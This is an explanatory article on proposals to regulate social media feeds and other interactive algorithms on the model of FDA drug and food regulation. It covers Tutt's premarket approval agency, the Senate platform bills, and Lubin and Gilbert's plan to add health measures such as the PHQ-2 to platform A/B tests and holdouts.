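# Continuous Assessment of How Interactive Algorithms Affect User Well-Being, on the Model of Food and Drug Regulation

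## What would be assessed, and how food and drug regulators work

Continuous assessment of interactive algorithms is a proposed form of regulation in which large online companies would keep measuring how their products affect users, and outsiders could check the results. An interactive algorithm is software, such as a social media feed, video recommender or chatbot, that chooses or writes what a person sees next in response to what that person does. A platform is an online service through which people find, share or receive content at large scale, run by a company that controls the algorithm. The proposals borrow from government regulation of food and medicines, especially by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some proposals would require an agency to approve algorithms before release, while others would require monitoring afterwards. Critics reject the comparison with food and drug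 regulation altogether.

### An ordinary change to a feed

Most changes to these products are small. Suppose the engineers at a video app want people to watch a little longer. (The app and its numbers are invented, but the procedure is standard.) Each time a user finishes a clip, a model predicts how long they would watch each of several hundred other clips and how likely they are to like, share or comment on each one. A formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results for each clip, and the clip with the highest total plays next. The engineers propose raising the weight on viewing time.

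Before everyone gets the new formula, the company runs an A/B test, a randomised experiment that lets engineers attribute a difference between two groups of users to a change in the product. A million users, picked at random, get the new formula for two weeks, while another million keep the old one. If users of the old feed watch for an average of 40 minutes a day, with a standard deviation (the usual spread of a measure in a population) of 45 minutes, the standard error of the comparison, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is 45 × √(2/1,000,000) minutes, or about four seconds. An extra 24 seconds a day with the new feed, a rise of one per cent, would be more than six standard errors from zero, and nobody on the team would seriously doubt that the increase was real.

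The engineers will also look at crashes, advertising revenue and the number of people who reported a clip or deleted the app. If none of that looks bad, the new formula goes to a tenth of users, then to half, then to everyone, and becomes the baseline for the next change. (Some companies also keep a holdout, a random group left on an older version for months, to see what many changes do together.)

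The team has measured engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time, replies, return visits and other recorded use. It has not measured well-being, meaning how well a person's life is going, which researchers usually study by asking people about mood, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression or loneliness. The extra 24 seconds might equally come from someone who has discovered a good cookery channel or someone who is still awake at one in the morning and wishes they weren't, and the two look alike in the viewing logs.

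The method does not require this omission. The company already splits users at random, which is the hard part, and it could ask a sample of both groups how they slept. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) builds on roughly this observation. It proposes that product teams track measures of population health alongside their growth targets and treat the health measures as limits. A company could maximise whatever it liked until it meaningfully affected the health of some population. Lubin and Gilbert would begin with mental health and social trust, where they expect the least political disagreement. The paper does not test this proposal, so it gives no evidence of how often such a limit would restrict a company.

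Lubin and Gilbert also distinguish acute harm from structural harm, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Acute harm is injury done in a short time by an identifiable act or item of content, such as a threat. Structural harm is injury that builds up in a defined population through repeated exposure to a system. Lubin and Gilbert list harassment, self-harm content, copyright infringement and pornography among acute harms, and discrimination, reduced belief in institutions and damage to mental health among structural ones. Platforms deal with acute harm through content moderation, in which reviewers or software compare a post with written rules and remove it if it breaks them.

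Moderation can do little about the invented feed. Over a year, the new formula might show a fifteen-year-old four thousand clips about dieting, none of which breaks a rule, so a moderator would find nothing to remove. Any injury would show up only when someone compared people who were shown those clips with similar people who were not. The two kinds of harm overlap more than a table of examples suggests, since a long run of self-harm posts sent to one teenager belongs to both. Still, the distinction explains why people who worry about structural harm turned to the FDA, a regulator that works with populations and trials.

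### Drugs: proof before sale

*How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) traces how Congress built the American system of drug regulation in stages. A 1906 law banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate commerce but did not require makers to show that a drug was safe or effective. In 1938 Congress required proof of safety before sale. It did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962, after thalidomide, a tranquilliser marketed in Europe, had caused deaths and birth defects. Under the resulting system of premarket approval, a company may not sell a drug until the regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective.

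The company needs permission much earlier than that, before it tests a new drug on people. It files an application with its animal data, manufacturing details and a plan of the study. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must already have agreed in writing that participants will know the drug is experimental and that any risk to them is necessary, explained and kept as small as possible. The FDA then has 30 days to object. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, the agency can impose a "clinical hold" if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, the investigators are unqualified, the material for participants is misleading or the application gives too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and more often the agency comments on the design and lets the trial go ahead.

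Testing on people runs in three phases:

- Phase 1 takes 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months. Researchers look for the dose a body can tolerate and for side effects that appear quickly.
- Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients over a period of months to two years. It adds safety data and helps researchers plan the next trials, but it is too small to show that the drug does any good.
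- Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, and its purpose is to show whether the drug benefits them.

According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs in phase 1 trials move on, as do 33% of those in phase 2 and 25 to 30% of those in phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

Before a trial starts, the company and the agency must agree on "end points", the outcomes that decide whether a drug has worked, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI regulation. If the outcome that matters takes years to arrive, they may accept a surrogate end point, a quicker measure closely linked to it. For example, a shrinking tumour can stand in for a cancer in remission. Proposals for platforms use surrogates too, called intermediate indicators. These are quickly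 measured signs, such as lost sleep or an unwanted contact, that are thought to predict a slower health outcome.

After the trials, the company submits everything in a new drug application. FDA reviewers assess whether the drug is safe and effective for the proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whether the label is right, and whether the factory can make the drug to a consistent quality. A standard review takes about ten months, and the target for priority cases is six, according to the Congressional Research Service. A drug can be approved even if it causes harm. Many cancer drugs carry risks that would be unacceptable in a headache remedy, but the agency approves them because the patients who take them stand to gain more than they lose.

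The statute requires "substantial evidence", which the FDA for decades generally read as two adequate and well-controlled trials, because a second trial makes it much less likely that an ineffective drug will be approved by chance. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, imagine a company testing inert substances. At the usual statistical threshold, one trial would wrongly show a benefit 250 times in 10,000. Two independent trials would both do so about 6 times in 10,000, since 0.025 × 0.025 is 0.000625.

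Prasad and Makary, who were then senior officials at the FDA, nevertheless announced in that article that a single trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Confirmatory evidence can be an account of how the drug acts in the body, or data from related drugs, animals or ordinary medical practice. They argue that biologists now understand far more about why a drug should work, and that a second trial adds little if both are poorly designed. Congress had allowed the single-trial route since 1997, so the announcement changed the agency's practice but not the law. The agency then issued a non-binding draft, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column of December 2026, the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued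 in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

In practice, the FDA had been moving toward approving drugs on the basis of a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Anyone who proposes "the FDA standard" as a model for platforms should therefore specify which period's standard they mean.

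### Drugs: what happens after approval

Regulators keep assessing drugs after approval because trials miss some harms. According to FDA training slides, the main reasons are that trials are small, usually leave out the very young and the very old, tend to exclude people who have other serious illnesses or take other medicines, and last weeks or months, while patients may take the drug for years. For example, if a drug badly harms one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will include no case of that harm.

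After a drug goes on sale, the FDA keeps collecting evidence about its harms, which regulators call post-market surveillance. Part of this work is passive, with the FDA waiting for doctors, patients and companies to report problems. Patients can choose whether to report, but federal regulations require companies to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of learning of it. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on most of the products it regulates. Until then, its staff had handled about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. A report shows that someone fell ill after taking a drug, but not that the drug caused the illness. The FDA also cannot calculate how common a reaction is from the number of reports, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. It uses the reports to spot clusters worth investigating.

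The FDA also actively looks for safety problems through its Sentinel Initiative, which, as the agency's *Step 5* explains, searches large collections of health records and insurance claims for signs that people taking a given drug have some problem more often than expected. The agency can also require the company to keep studying a drug after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material) that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, or 88%, came with at least one compulsory further study.

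When new evidence about a drug is unfavorable, the mildest response is a change to the label, up to a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The agency can also restrict distribution, send the company a public warning letter, or withdraw approval. Under the eCFR, it can withdraw approval if new information, weighed with the old, reveals that the drug is "not shown to be safe" in its approved use, or that substantial evidence of its effect is lacking. On that wording, the FDA need not prove that a drug is dangerous, because the case the company made to win approval must still hold in light of the new evidence.

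Regulators use these powers regularly. According to FDA slides, 32% of 222 new medicines approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a boxed warning, a safety communication from the agency or a withdrawal for safety reasons. The rate was higher among psychiatric drugs and among those approved on an accelerated timetable. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs approved on such a timetable between 2011 and 2020. Thirty-six had a later safety action, typically a new warning, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. Only two were withdrawn for safety reasons. Fast-tracked cancer drugs are not typical, but the pattern of many corrections and few removals is what one would expect given the wider set of powers.

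Companies also generally need the FDA's agreement before changing an approved drug's formulation, strength or label.

### Food: control of the process

Unlike new drugs, most new foods don't need the FDA's approval before they are sold. The agency regulates most food other than meat and poultry, which mostly fall to the Department of Agriculture. A company can invent a biscuit and sell it without running a trial. Congress never required trials for biscuits, partly because people have long eaten flour, butter and sugar, and partly because food usually makes people ill when something gets into a particular batch, which a study of the recipe could not catch. New additives are the main exception. Since 1958, a maker has needed the FDA's consent to use one unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe, and companies have long been able to make that judgement themselves.

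The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires most food plants to carry out a hazard analysis instead of seeking approval. A peanut butter maker, for example, first lists the foreseeable hazards, such as *Salmonella* on the raw nuts, poisons from mould, and slivers of metal from the grinder. It judges how likely and how serious each hazard would be without any control. For each one that needs a control, it chooses a step that deals with the hazard and sets a measurable limit, such as a roasting time and temperature that kill *Salmonella*. Staff record the temperature of every batch, hold back any batch that falls short, and periodically check that the whole system works. The firm must redo the analysis at least every three years, and sooner if a significant change in the plant could bring in a new hazard. The FDA does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors visit, sometimes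 unannounced, and compare the plan and records with what they see in the factory. The law calls for inspections of high-risk American plants at least once every three years and of others at least once every five.

Some contamination of food is unavoidable, so the FDA publishes defect action levels, the amounts of natural debris at which it will treat a food as adulterated. For peanut butter, the level is an average of 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams. Manufacturers may not treat these levels as an allowance. A firm with a filthy plant is breaking the law even if its jars fall below the level, and it may not dilute a bad lot with a good one to meet it. The levels cover only defects that pose no hazard to health, which limits their use as a precedent for "acceptable" harm from an algorithm. For contaminants that can injure people, such as the mould poison aflatoxin, the agency sets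 separate and much stricter limits.

Food labels inform buyers and leave the choice to them. Packaging must list ingredients, nutritional content and major allergens, so a food that is harmless to most people but deadly to a few can stay on sale.

When these safeguards fail, the remedy is a recall. A food company must generally tell the FDA within 24 hours if it finds a reasonable probability that something it has shipped will cause serious illness or death. It then traces the affected lots, pulls them from shops and warns the public. Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order a food recall if the company refuses, but it rarely has to. The AI Now Institute notes that most recalls of FDA-regulated products are voluntary, though a firm that ignores a request risks enforcement. A recall usually covers particular lots rather than the whole product, and the same brand may be back on sale within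 weeks.

Reformers have suggested a counterpart on platforms for nearly every one of these tools.

| Tool for drugs or food | Proposed counterpart for platforms |
|---|---|
| Permission to test on people | Outside ethical review of experiments on users |
| Phased trials | A/B tests and staged releases that record well-being as well as engagement |
| Premarket approval | An agency's consent before a major new algorithm or feature goes live |
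| Surrogate end points | Intermediate indicators, such as lost sleep or unwanted contacts |
| Adverse event reports | A public channel for reports of harm, with a duty on companies to pass on serious ones |
| Required studies after approval | Long-running holdouts, user surveys and data access for independent researchers |
| Hazard analysis | A yearly assessment of the risks a service poses to its users and to society |
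| Limits on defects and contaminants | A ceiling on measured harm in a population, below which the company may optimise freely |
| Inspection | Independent audit |
| Labelling | Warning labels and published safety ratings |
| Recall or withdrawal | An order to reverse a change or switch off a feature |

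## Approval before release: an agency modelled on the FDA

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a US Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed that companies should need a government agency's consent before distributing certain kinds of software. He was thinking more of self-driving cars, surgery and the power grid than of social media. His article is still the most useful place to start because it explains why anyone would want advance approval when the courts already exist.

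### Why Tutt thinks lawsuits come too late

Tutt begins with a change in how engineers build software. They used to write out every instruction, so when a program failed they could read through the instructions to find the mistake. Increasingly they train programs on large amounts of data instead, which makes the results hard to predict and the errors hard to explain. His example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered "Toronto" to a clue about airports in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM's engineers had several theories about why, but did not really know and had no ready way to stop it happening again.

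Criminal law and tort law (under which injured people sue for compensation) mostly apply after an injury, and somebody has to prove fault. Courts have a workable standard for when a driver is negligent, but none for a program, which might cause one crash to avoid a worse one. Even with a clear legal standard, a victim would struggle to trace the harm. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the cause could be a programmer's typo, past discrimination reflected in the training data, or chance. Responsibility may also be split among firms. One can write the code, another can sell the training data, and a customer can adapt both for a purpose that neither anticipated.

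Tutt adds that some algorithms may do harm slowly and others may fail rarely but disastrously, and that courts and markets would be slow to correct either. This is the part of the argument that best fits feeds. A fifteen-year-old who had watched four thousand dieting clips would have to show that the clips, rather than school, family or the rest of the internet, had made them ill, and they would already have become ill by then.

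He would give a new federal agency three powers. One is to sort algorithms into classes, for which he sketches a scale of complexity. Type 0 is a "white box" whose instructions fully determine what it does. Type 1 varies in its behaviour but is easy to predict and explain, while Type 2, the "black box", is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Type 3 matches human intelligence, and Type 4 can improve itself. Most programs would fall low on the scale and go unregulated.

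The agency could also bar an algorithm from the market until trials had shown it to be safe and effective. For a self-driving car, Tutt suggests requiring 95% confidence that it will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. Even if its test cars had no fatal accidents, a company would need to drive them about 265 million miles to pass, by the usual formula for rare events. The agency could approve a program for limited use, such as cruise control on highways only, and penalise companies that went beyond that use.

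Finally, the agency could require disclosure, which could range from letting a few outside experts examine the code in confidence to making a company publish technical details even if they were trade secrets.

Tutt's last argument is historical. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, without testing the mixture on animals or people. More than a hundred people died, including children, and Congress passed the 1938 drug law in response. Thalidomide similarly led to the 1962 law. Tutt expects algorithms to cause comparable crises and thinks Congress should act before they do. But the 1937 deaths could be traced to a specific product. Structural harm may never produce an event like that, so Congress might never act if it waits for one.

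It is also doubtful whether Tutt's agency would review feeds. Tutt is worried about software that fails, and he describes programs that predict which films people will want to watch as "not necessarily dangerous if they fail". Critics of feeds are mostly worried about what happens when the software works as intended. The ranking model behind a modern feed would probably count as Type 2 on Tutt's scale, but the scale measures complexity, and a program can be complex without being harmful.

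### Extending the idea to feeds

The mathematician Hannah Fry made a broader case in a 2018 interview with Michael Segal, *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*. She compared the present to the days when anyone could put coloured liquid in a bottle and sell it as medicine. A poison is obvious if a customer drinks it and collapses the next day, but subtler effects take experts to detect. Fry does not expect ordinary people to learn enough statistics to inspect an algorithm, and she does not trust a voluntary code of conduct for data scientists. She wants a government body to check that algorithms do what their makers say and that the benefits to society outweigh the harms, while protecting the makers' intellectual property.

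This argument applies well to feeds. A viewer can tell that a clip was boring, but not whether a year of clips made them more anxious, because they can't know how they would have felt after a year of watching something else.

In Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell criticized feeds directly, arguing that designers wrongly assumed people's tastes are fixed. Software that learns from every click can get more clicks by finding out what a person likes or by making that person easier to predict. They believe that feeds have changed people in this way on a global scale, pushing them toward extremes and eroding civility and trust. If they are right, a feed can do damage while working exactly as its engineers intended. Ordinary software tests would miss this damage because they check that new code runs properly and does not break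 the rest of the system. The article compares such testing to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients.

Under the proposal, companies would release algorithms in stages. A company would first run a simulation of society, similar to the models that political scientists and intelligence agencies build of food crises and epidemics, to look for knock-on effects such as resentment between groups. It would then try the algorithm on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. The oversight body would include psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers and economists. "Trigger points" would determine which code needed review and how closely, much as the FDA regulates nutritional supplements less strictly than drugs.

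The article is a short opinion piece and cites no experiment showing that feeds change tastes in this way. Its simulation stage looks the weakest, because simulated users react however their programmers assumed they would, whereas an animal test puts the real substance into a living body. The small-group stage is far more practical, since platforms already release changes that way, but it could miss the social harms that are the article's main concern. If a feed makes politics nastier, it does so partly through what people post to one another, so a few thousand users on the new feed, surrounded by millions on the old one, might never show the effect.

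### What approval achieved for drugs, and where it failed

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) came out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists who asked whether AI needs an FDA. Its best argument for approval concerns knowledge more than safety. Citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, it notes that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator made sales depend on evidence. Companies then paid for research, and a field of expertise grew up around it. The FDA also analyses company data itself and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Doctors and insurers provide a further check, because they can decline to prescribe or pay for a drug whose evidence they find weak, whereas no one plays that role between a feed and its users.

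Approval also gives the regulator leverage at the right time. A drug company is most eager to cooperate before it has anything to sell, whereas the largest technology firms can treat a later fine as a routine expense. I think the best argument for approval is that it allows testing while only some users have a new feed, so researchers can compare them with everyone else. After a full release, that comparison group is gone unless the company has kept a holdout.

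The FDA model also has risks, because the agency has close ties to the companies it regulates. By one estimate from 2022, company fees pay for 65% of its work. It negotiates five-year agreements with the industry on how to use the money, and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. It meets with industry much more often than with the public. Staff also move between the agency and industry. As FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb promoted follow-on versions of biologic drugs. Within four months of announcing his resignation, he joined the board of Pfizer, a leading maker of them. This does not prove a favour, but officials who hope for a better-paid industry job have a reason to go easy on future employers. A regulator of algorithms would probably also have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell products it would be judging.

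AI Now also finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug is on sale. This weakness is tolerable for drugs because the tablet sold in year five is the same one the FDA approved. A feed may be very different by then, so a platform regulator would rely most on its powers after release, which are the ones the FDA exercises least effectively.

Many participants in the meeting concluded that AI does not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". AI Now thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because testers can judge an application in the setting where people use it. On that reasoning, approval before release would suit a feed better than a large language model.

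### Dose, benefit and new products

A feed is hard to test the way drugs are tested because its dose is hard to define. A drug's dose is measured in milligrams. Viewing time is a less precise measure of a feed's dose, because two people who each watch for 40 minutes may see entirely different clips, such as cookery for one and dieting for the other. The company releases a rule for choosing clips, and that rule gives every user a different exposure.

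A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing everyone assigned to the new feed with everyone assigned to the old one, regardless of what they watched. This would measure the average effect of releasing the new version, which the regulator needs to know to decide on approval. It would not show how many minutes a day are safe, and a good average could hide serious harm to a small group. Tutt's conditional approval would help if the regulator could identify that group in advance. The regulator might, for example, allow a feature only for adults.

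The benefit is harder to define. The FDA can approve a dangerous cancer drug because it knows what the drug is for. AI Now points out that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make specific, testable claims, and much the same is true of feeds. A platform might say that its feed entertains people or connects them with friends, and cite viewing time as proof. AI Now argues that efficacy should not be measured mainly by profit or growth, which would rule out that evidence. But if the regulator chose the measure, officials would be deciding what people ought to get out of their leisure.

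The agency could require evidence of safety but not of efficacy, as American drug law did between 1938 and 1962. A platform would have to show that a new feed leaves users no worse off than the old one, within an agreed margin. This test is much more workable, but it accepts the existing feed as the standard, however bad that feed may be. Without a measure of benefit, the regulator also could not sensibly judge a feature that helps many lonely people and harms a few.

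An agency could also struggle to keep up with the pace of change. If each review took ten months, like the FDA's standard one, a platform that made one change a day would have about 300 more waiting by the time the agency finished the first. Freezing the code would not solve this, because a model that keeps learning from users' clicks can behave differently even when its code stays the same. AI Now similarly contrasts a drug, "a fixed object", with AI systems that vary after release.

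Supporters of approval can reply that only major changes need review. Groth and Tutt both assume this, Groth in proposing trigger points and Tutt in proposing risk classes. Sensible triggers might include giving the ranking formula a new goal, adding a feature such as autoplay, or opening a product to children. A regulator could write such a list fairly easily, and limiting review to the changes on it would remove most of the burden.

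A rule that required approval only for major changes would also miss gradual ones. In the invented video app, one adjustment raised viewing time by one per cent, from an average of 40 minutes a day, which no regulator would call major. Fifty such adjustments would bring the average to about 66 minutes, and a company could get the same result by splitting one large change into small ones. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare the current product with the last version it approved, and require a new review when the total difference passed a set limit. The company would then need to keep measuring between approvals, so even a system of advance approval would depend on continuous monitoring.

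### The bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed regulators for platforms, but the two main Senate bills would not require approval for each new algorithm. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022. He reintroduced it with Senator Peter Welch in May 2023, two days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI (Axios, 2023).

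The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* would create a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party. For "systemically important" platforms, the commission would decide whether to write rules on recommendation systems, outside audits, and regular public assessments of how harmful content spreads. It would have to write a design code for children's use of platforms, including a list of prohibited features. The bill's definition of an algorithmic process includes software that generates content, so the bill could cover chatbots as well as feeds.

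Bennet's bill addresses some of the conflicts of interest that AI Now found at the FDA. Commissioners, their staff and their immediate families could not hold a financial interest in companies with significant business under the commission's authority, although the commission could waive the rule for staff with minimal interests. Industry would still have a formal role, because platforms would fill six of the 18 seats on a Code Council that would propose standards. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024), the council's recommendations would be binding only if the commission approved them.

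Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a tougher bill in July 2023, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, 2023). Dominant platforms could lose their licence to operate if they broke the law repeatedly, and companies that process personal data would have a duty to reduce harms, including addictive behaviour. The licence would give the regulator something like the FDA's leverage, but it would apply to the company rather than to each product, and the company could lose it only after violations. The trade association CCIA (2023) opposed the bill, arguing that technology companies already answer to the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and several other agencies. That is true, but none of those agencies requires evidence about well-being before a company changes its feed.

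The four sponsors wrote jointly to the Senate majority leader in January 2024 to ask for a new agency. Neither bill passed, and both lapsed when that Congress ended. *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), a 31 March 2026 survey of proposals for a digital regulator, lists 2023 as the last year anyone introduced either bill. It also includes John Wihbey's 2025 proposal to punish irresponsible platforms by stopping them from adding users or advertisers. This could hurt a large company more than a fine would, and it would not require a regulator to review code.

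Some in Congress have since taken an interest in testing AI models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported in July that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment, along with a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

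## Building health measures into the platform's own experiments

In 2023, Lubin and Gilbert proposed starting with tracking feeds, without approving them in advance. A regulator that did approve feeds in advance would still have to track how far each one had drifted since its last approval. Under their proposal, a company could change its product as often as it liked without permission, provided that its A/B tests included health measures. If users' mental health or their trust in other people got meaningfully worse, the company would have to act, in the simplest case by going back to the previous version.

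Lubin had run the White House Office of Digital Strategy under President Obama, and Gilbert worked on AI ethics. They talked to product teams at large companies while writing the proposal, and much of it is based on routines those teams already follow.

### Measuring before explaining

Lubin and Gilbert model their approach more on nineteenth-century public health than on the FDA. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump on Broad Street. He did not know about the bacterium responsible, and many reformers still blamed foul-smelling air, but his evidence about who fell ill was enough to act on. By the same reasoning, Lubin and Gilbert would not wait for psychologists to settle whether a feed makes teenagers unhappy through envy, lost sleep or something else. If teenagers with a new feed ended up worse off than those with the old one, the company could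 withdraw the new feed and look for the reason later.

This only works if somebody assigns the feeds at random. In *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (2023), an article on the proposal, Lubin and Gilbert compare a platform's raw data to the results of a drug trial with no record of who took the drug and who took the placebo. Outside researchers have tried to run their own experiments, but their options are limited, as Thorburn, Stray and Bengani describe in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (2024). A researcher can build a mock social network, but people may behave differently on it than on the real one. A browser extension can rearrange a real feed, but not in a phone app, and by some estimates phones account for more than 80% of social media use. Meanwhile, large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results.

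A company that measures only engagement could also misread a harmful change as a success. Suppose people who feel low scroll for longer. The ranking system treats the extra viewing as a sign that it chose well and shows them more of the same. They feel worse and scroll more. Viewing time rises with each cycle, so the engineers see no reason to intervene. Lubin and Gilbert describe health measures as a "breaker" on such loops, because a depression score could reveal harm that engineers would miss by looking only at viewing time.

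Lubin and Gilbert also prefer to regulate outcomes because nobody would have to rule on particular posts. Evaluators would judge only whether people who received a certain version of the feed were doing worse, not whether a dieting clip was acceptable. They hope this would help the scheme survive a free-speech challenge in American courts, though they concede that the question is open.

### What the tests would ask

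A measure would have to meet three requirements before it could limit what a company does. It must be *actionable*, meaning that the product team gets the result while still deciding what to do, rather than from a later audit. It must be *critical*, which in practice means that it concerns the health of a defined group or the working of basic institutions. Designers would keep their discretion over everything else. Finally, the measure must be *comparable*, meaning simple and standard enough for evaluators to compare features or products.

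The first two requirements often conflict. A diagnosed eating disorder is clearly critical, but it may take years to develop, which is too long for a team that makes decisions every few weeks. Data on viewing after midnight are available the next morning, but such viewing matters only if it predicts something worse.

Lubin and Gilbert would leave the choice of measures to a panel of experts. Their main candidates for mental health are short questionnaires that doctors and researchers already use. The two-question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-2) asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had little interest or pleasure in doing things, and how often they have felt down, depressed or hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", and clinicians commonly ask further questions if the total is 3 or more. The PHQ-8 adds questions on sleep, tiredness,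 appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, and unusual slowness or restlessness. It leaves out the full version's ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm. A company could hardly ask millions of people that question unless it was ready to help those who reported such thoughts.

Researchers usually measure social trust with the "general trust question", which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them. The Pew Research Center has also asked whether most people would take advantage of you if they got the chance or try to be fair, and whether they mostly try to help others or look out for themselves.

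With the Photographic Affect Meter, a person reports their mood without words, by tapping the photograph in a set that best matches it. An app could show the photographs between two clips. Lubin and Gilbert also mention questionnaires on anxiety, stress and eating disorders, and sleep or heart-rate data from the phones and fitness devices of users who volunteer it.

Each of these measures is weak evidence about one person on one day. Someone may have a high PHQ-2 score because a parent is dying, for example. But an A/B test compares large groups, and random assignment spreads such people roughly evenly between them.

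The proposal offers some early evidence that content can move these scores. One of its authors ran randomised trials with Fellow Americans, a non-profit that makes and tests persuasive digital content. During the pandemic, its most effective messages were first-person accounts by health professionals, especially nurses, of emergency rooms made worse by people who ignored safety rules. These shifted viewers' opinions in the intended direction but also tended to reduce social trust. Later messages about people succeeding together persuaded viewers without the same loss of trust. In a separate test of 25 Super Bowl commercials, some raised trust and others lowered it.

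These trials measured immediate reactions in a controlled setting, and Lubin and Gilbert expect the effects to fade. The trials did not measure how much a real feed changes anyone. They do show a difficulty with the plan, because a strict limit on lost trust would have counted the nurses' appeals as harmful, while Lubin and Gilbert believe those messages were probably worth the lost trust.

### When a company would run them

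Health measures are easiest to add when a platform releases a major feature or a new recommender system in stages. Evaluators would add the health questions to the early stages and compare people who had the new feature or system with people who did not.

Most changes are much smaller, and nobody could detect the effect of one adjusted weight on depression. Lubin and Gilbert would not ask a company to try. They would exempt trivial changes, such as a new button colour, and test the rest in batches. Many product teams already keep their own holdout, so the evaluators would survey that holdout and the team's other users, usually once a quarter. The team could ship a slightly harmful change if the batch as a whole did no harm, which leaves engineers free to make trade-offs.

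The broadest test uses a *universal holdout*, a random group of users who receive no updates to any part of the product. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect of all the company's decisions, including any harm that arises only when changes are combined. Lubin and Gilbert consider this the easiest version to introduce, especially for a company whose teams keep no holdouts. If the result is bad, the company rolls the product back to the last tested version.

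A universal holdout can show that the platform's changes harmed users overall, but not which change was responsible. The company would need the smaller holdouts to find that out.

Lubin and Gilbert suggest duties that increase with the size of the audience, partly to spare start-ups:

| Monthly users | Suggested duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring possible structural harms |
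| 10 million | Collect data on those harms consistently |
| 50 million | Undergo enforceable quarterly assessments of the whole product, with separate results for key groups |
| 100 million | Undergo the same assessments monthly, plus tests of particular releases in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

They offer these numbers as one option and would also accept a single threshold of a tenth of the population, like the EU's. The duties would extend beyond social media to services such as Netflix and to search engines with built-in generative AI. The duties would cover the software that promotes content but not the content itself, so Netflix could still make whatever films it wanted.

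The administrative plan has nine steps. The first two are to choose the harms to address and the measures to use, including the size of effect that triggers intervention and the groups that need separate results. The next two are to decide which products are large enough to be covered and what tools will collect the data. Evaluators independent of the product team then analyze the data under published reporting rules. If they find harm, one procedure tracks the company's repairs and another escalates the case if the repairs fail or are never made. The last step is to set up a way to revise the plan as evidence accumulates.

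The evaluators would probably come from universities or non-profits and could not have a financial stake in the result. Raw data would stay on the company's systems, and only people working on a given evaluation could see it. Users would be told that they might contribute to evaluations, but not which question a test was meant to answer. The evaluators would publish results for groups, with nothing that identified a person.

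### One quarter at the video app

Suppose the video app from the earlier example has 60 million monthly users, a tenth of them teenagers. (All figures here are invented.) At that size, it must be assessed every quarter. Before the quarter begins, an expert panel chooses the PHQ-2 and sets two limits. The share of users who score 3 or more may not rise by more than one percentage point overall or two percentage points among teenagers.

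On 1 January the company randomly picks 600,000 users, one in every hundred, and stops updating their app except for security fixes. Everyone else gets each change as the engineers finish it. By late March they have received 80 changes, including a new autoplay feature and a dozen adjustments to the ranking formula, all of which did well in their own A/B tests.

In the last two weeks of March, the evaluators send the PHQ-2 to the whole holdout and to another 600,000 users picked at random from the rest. One person in ten replies, which gives 60,000 answers from each group, including 6,000 from teenagers.

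| Share scoring 3 or more | Holdout | Updated app | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Teenagers | 25.0% | 28.0% | +3.0 |
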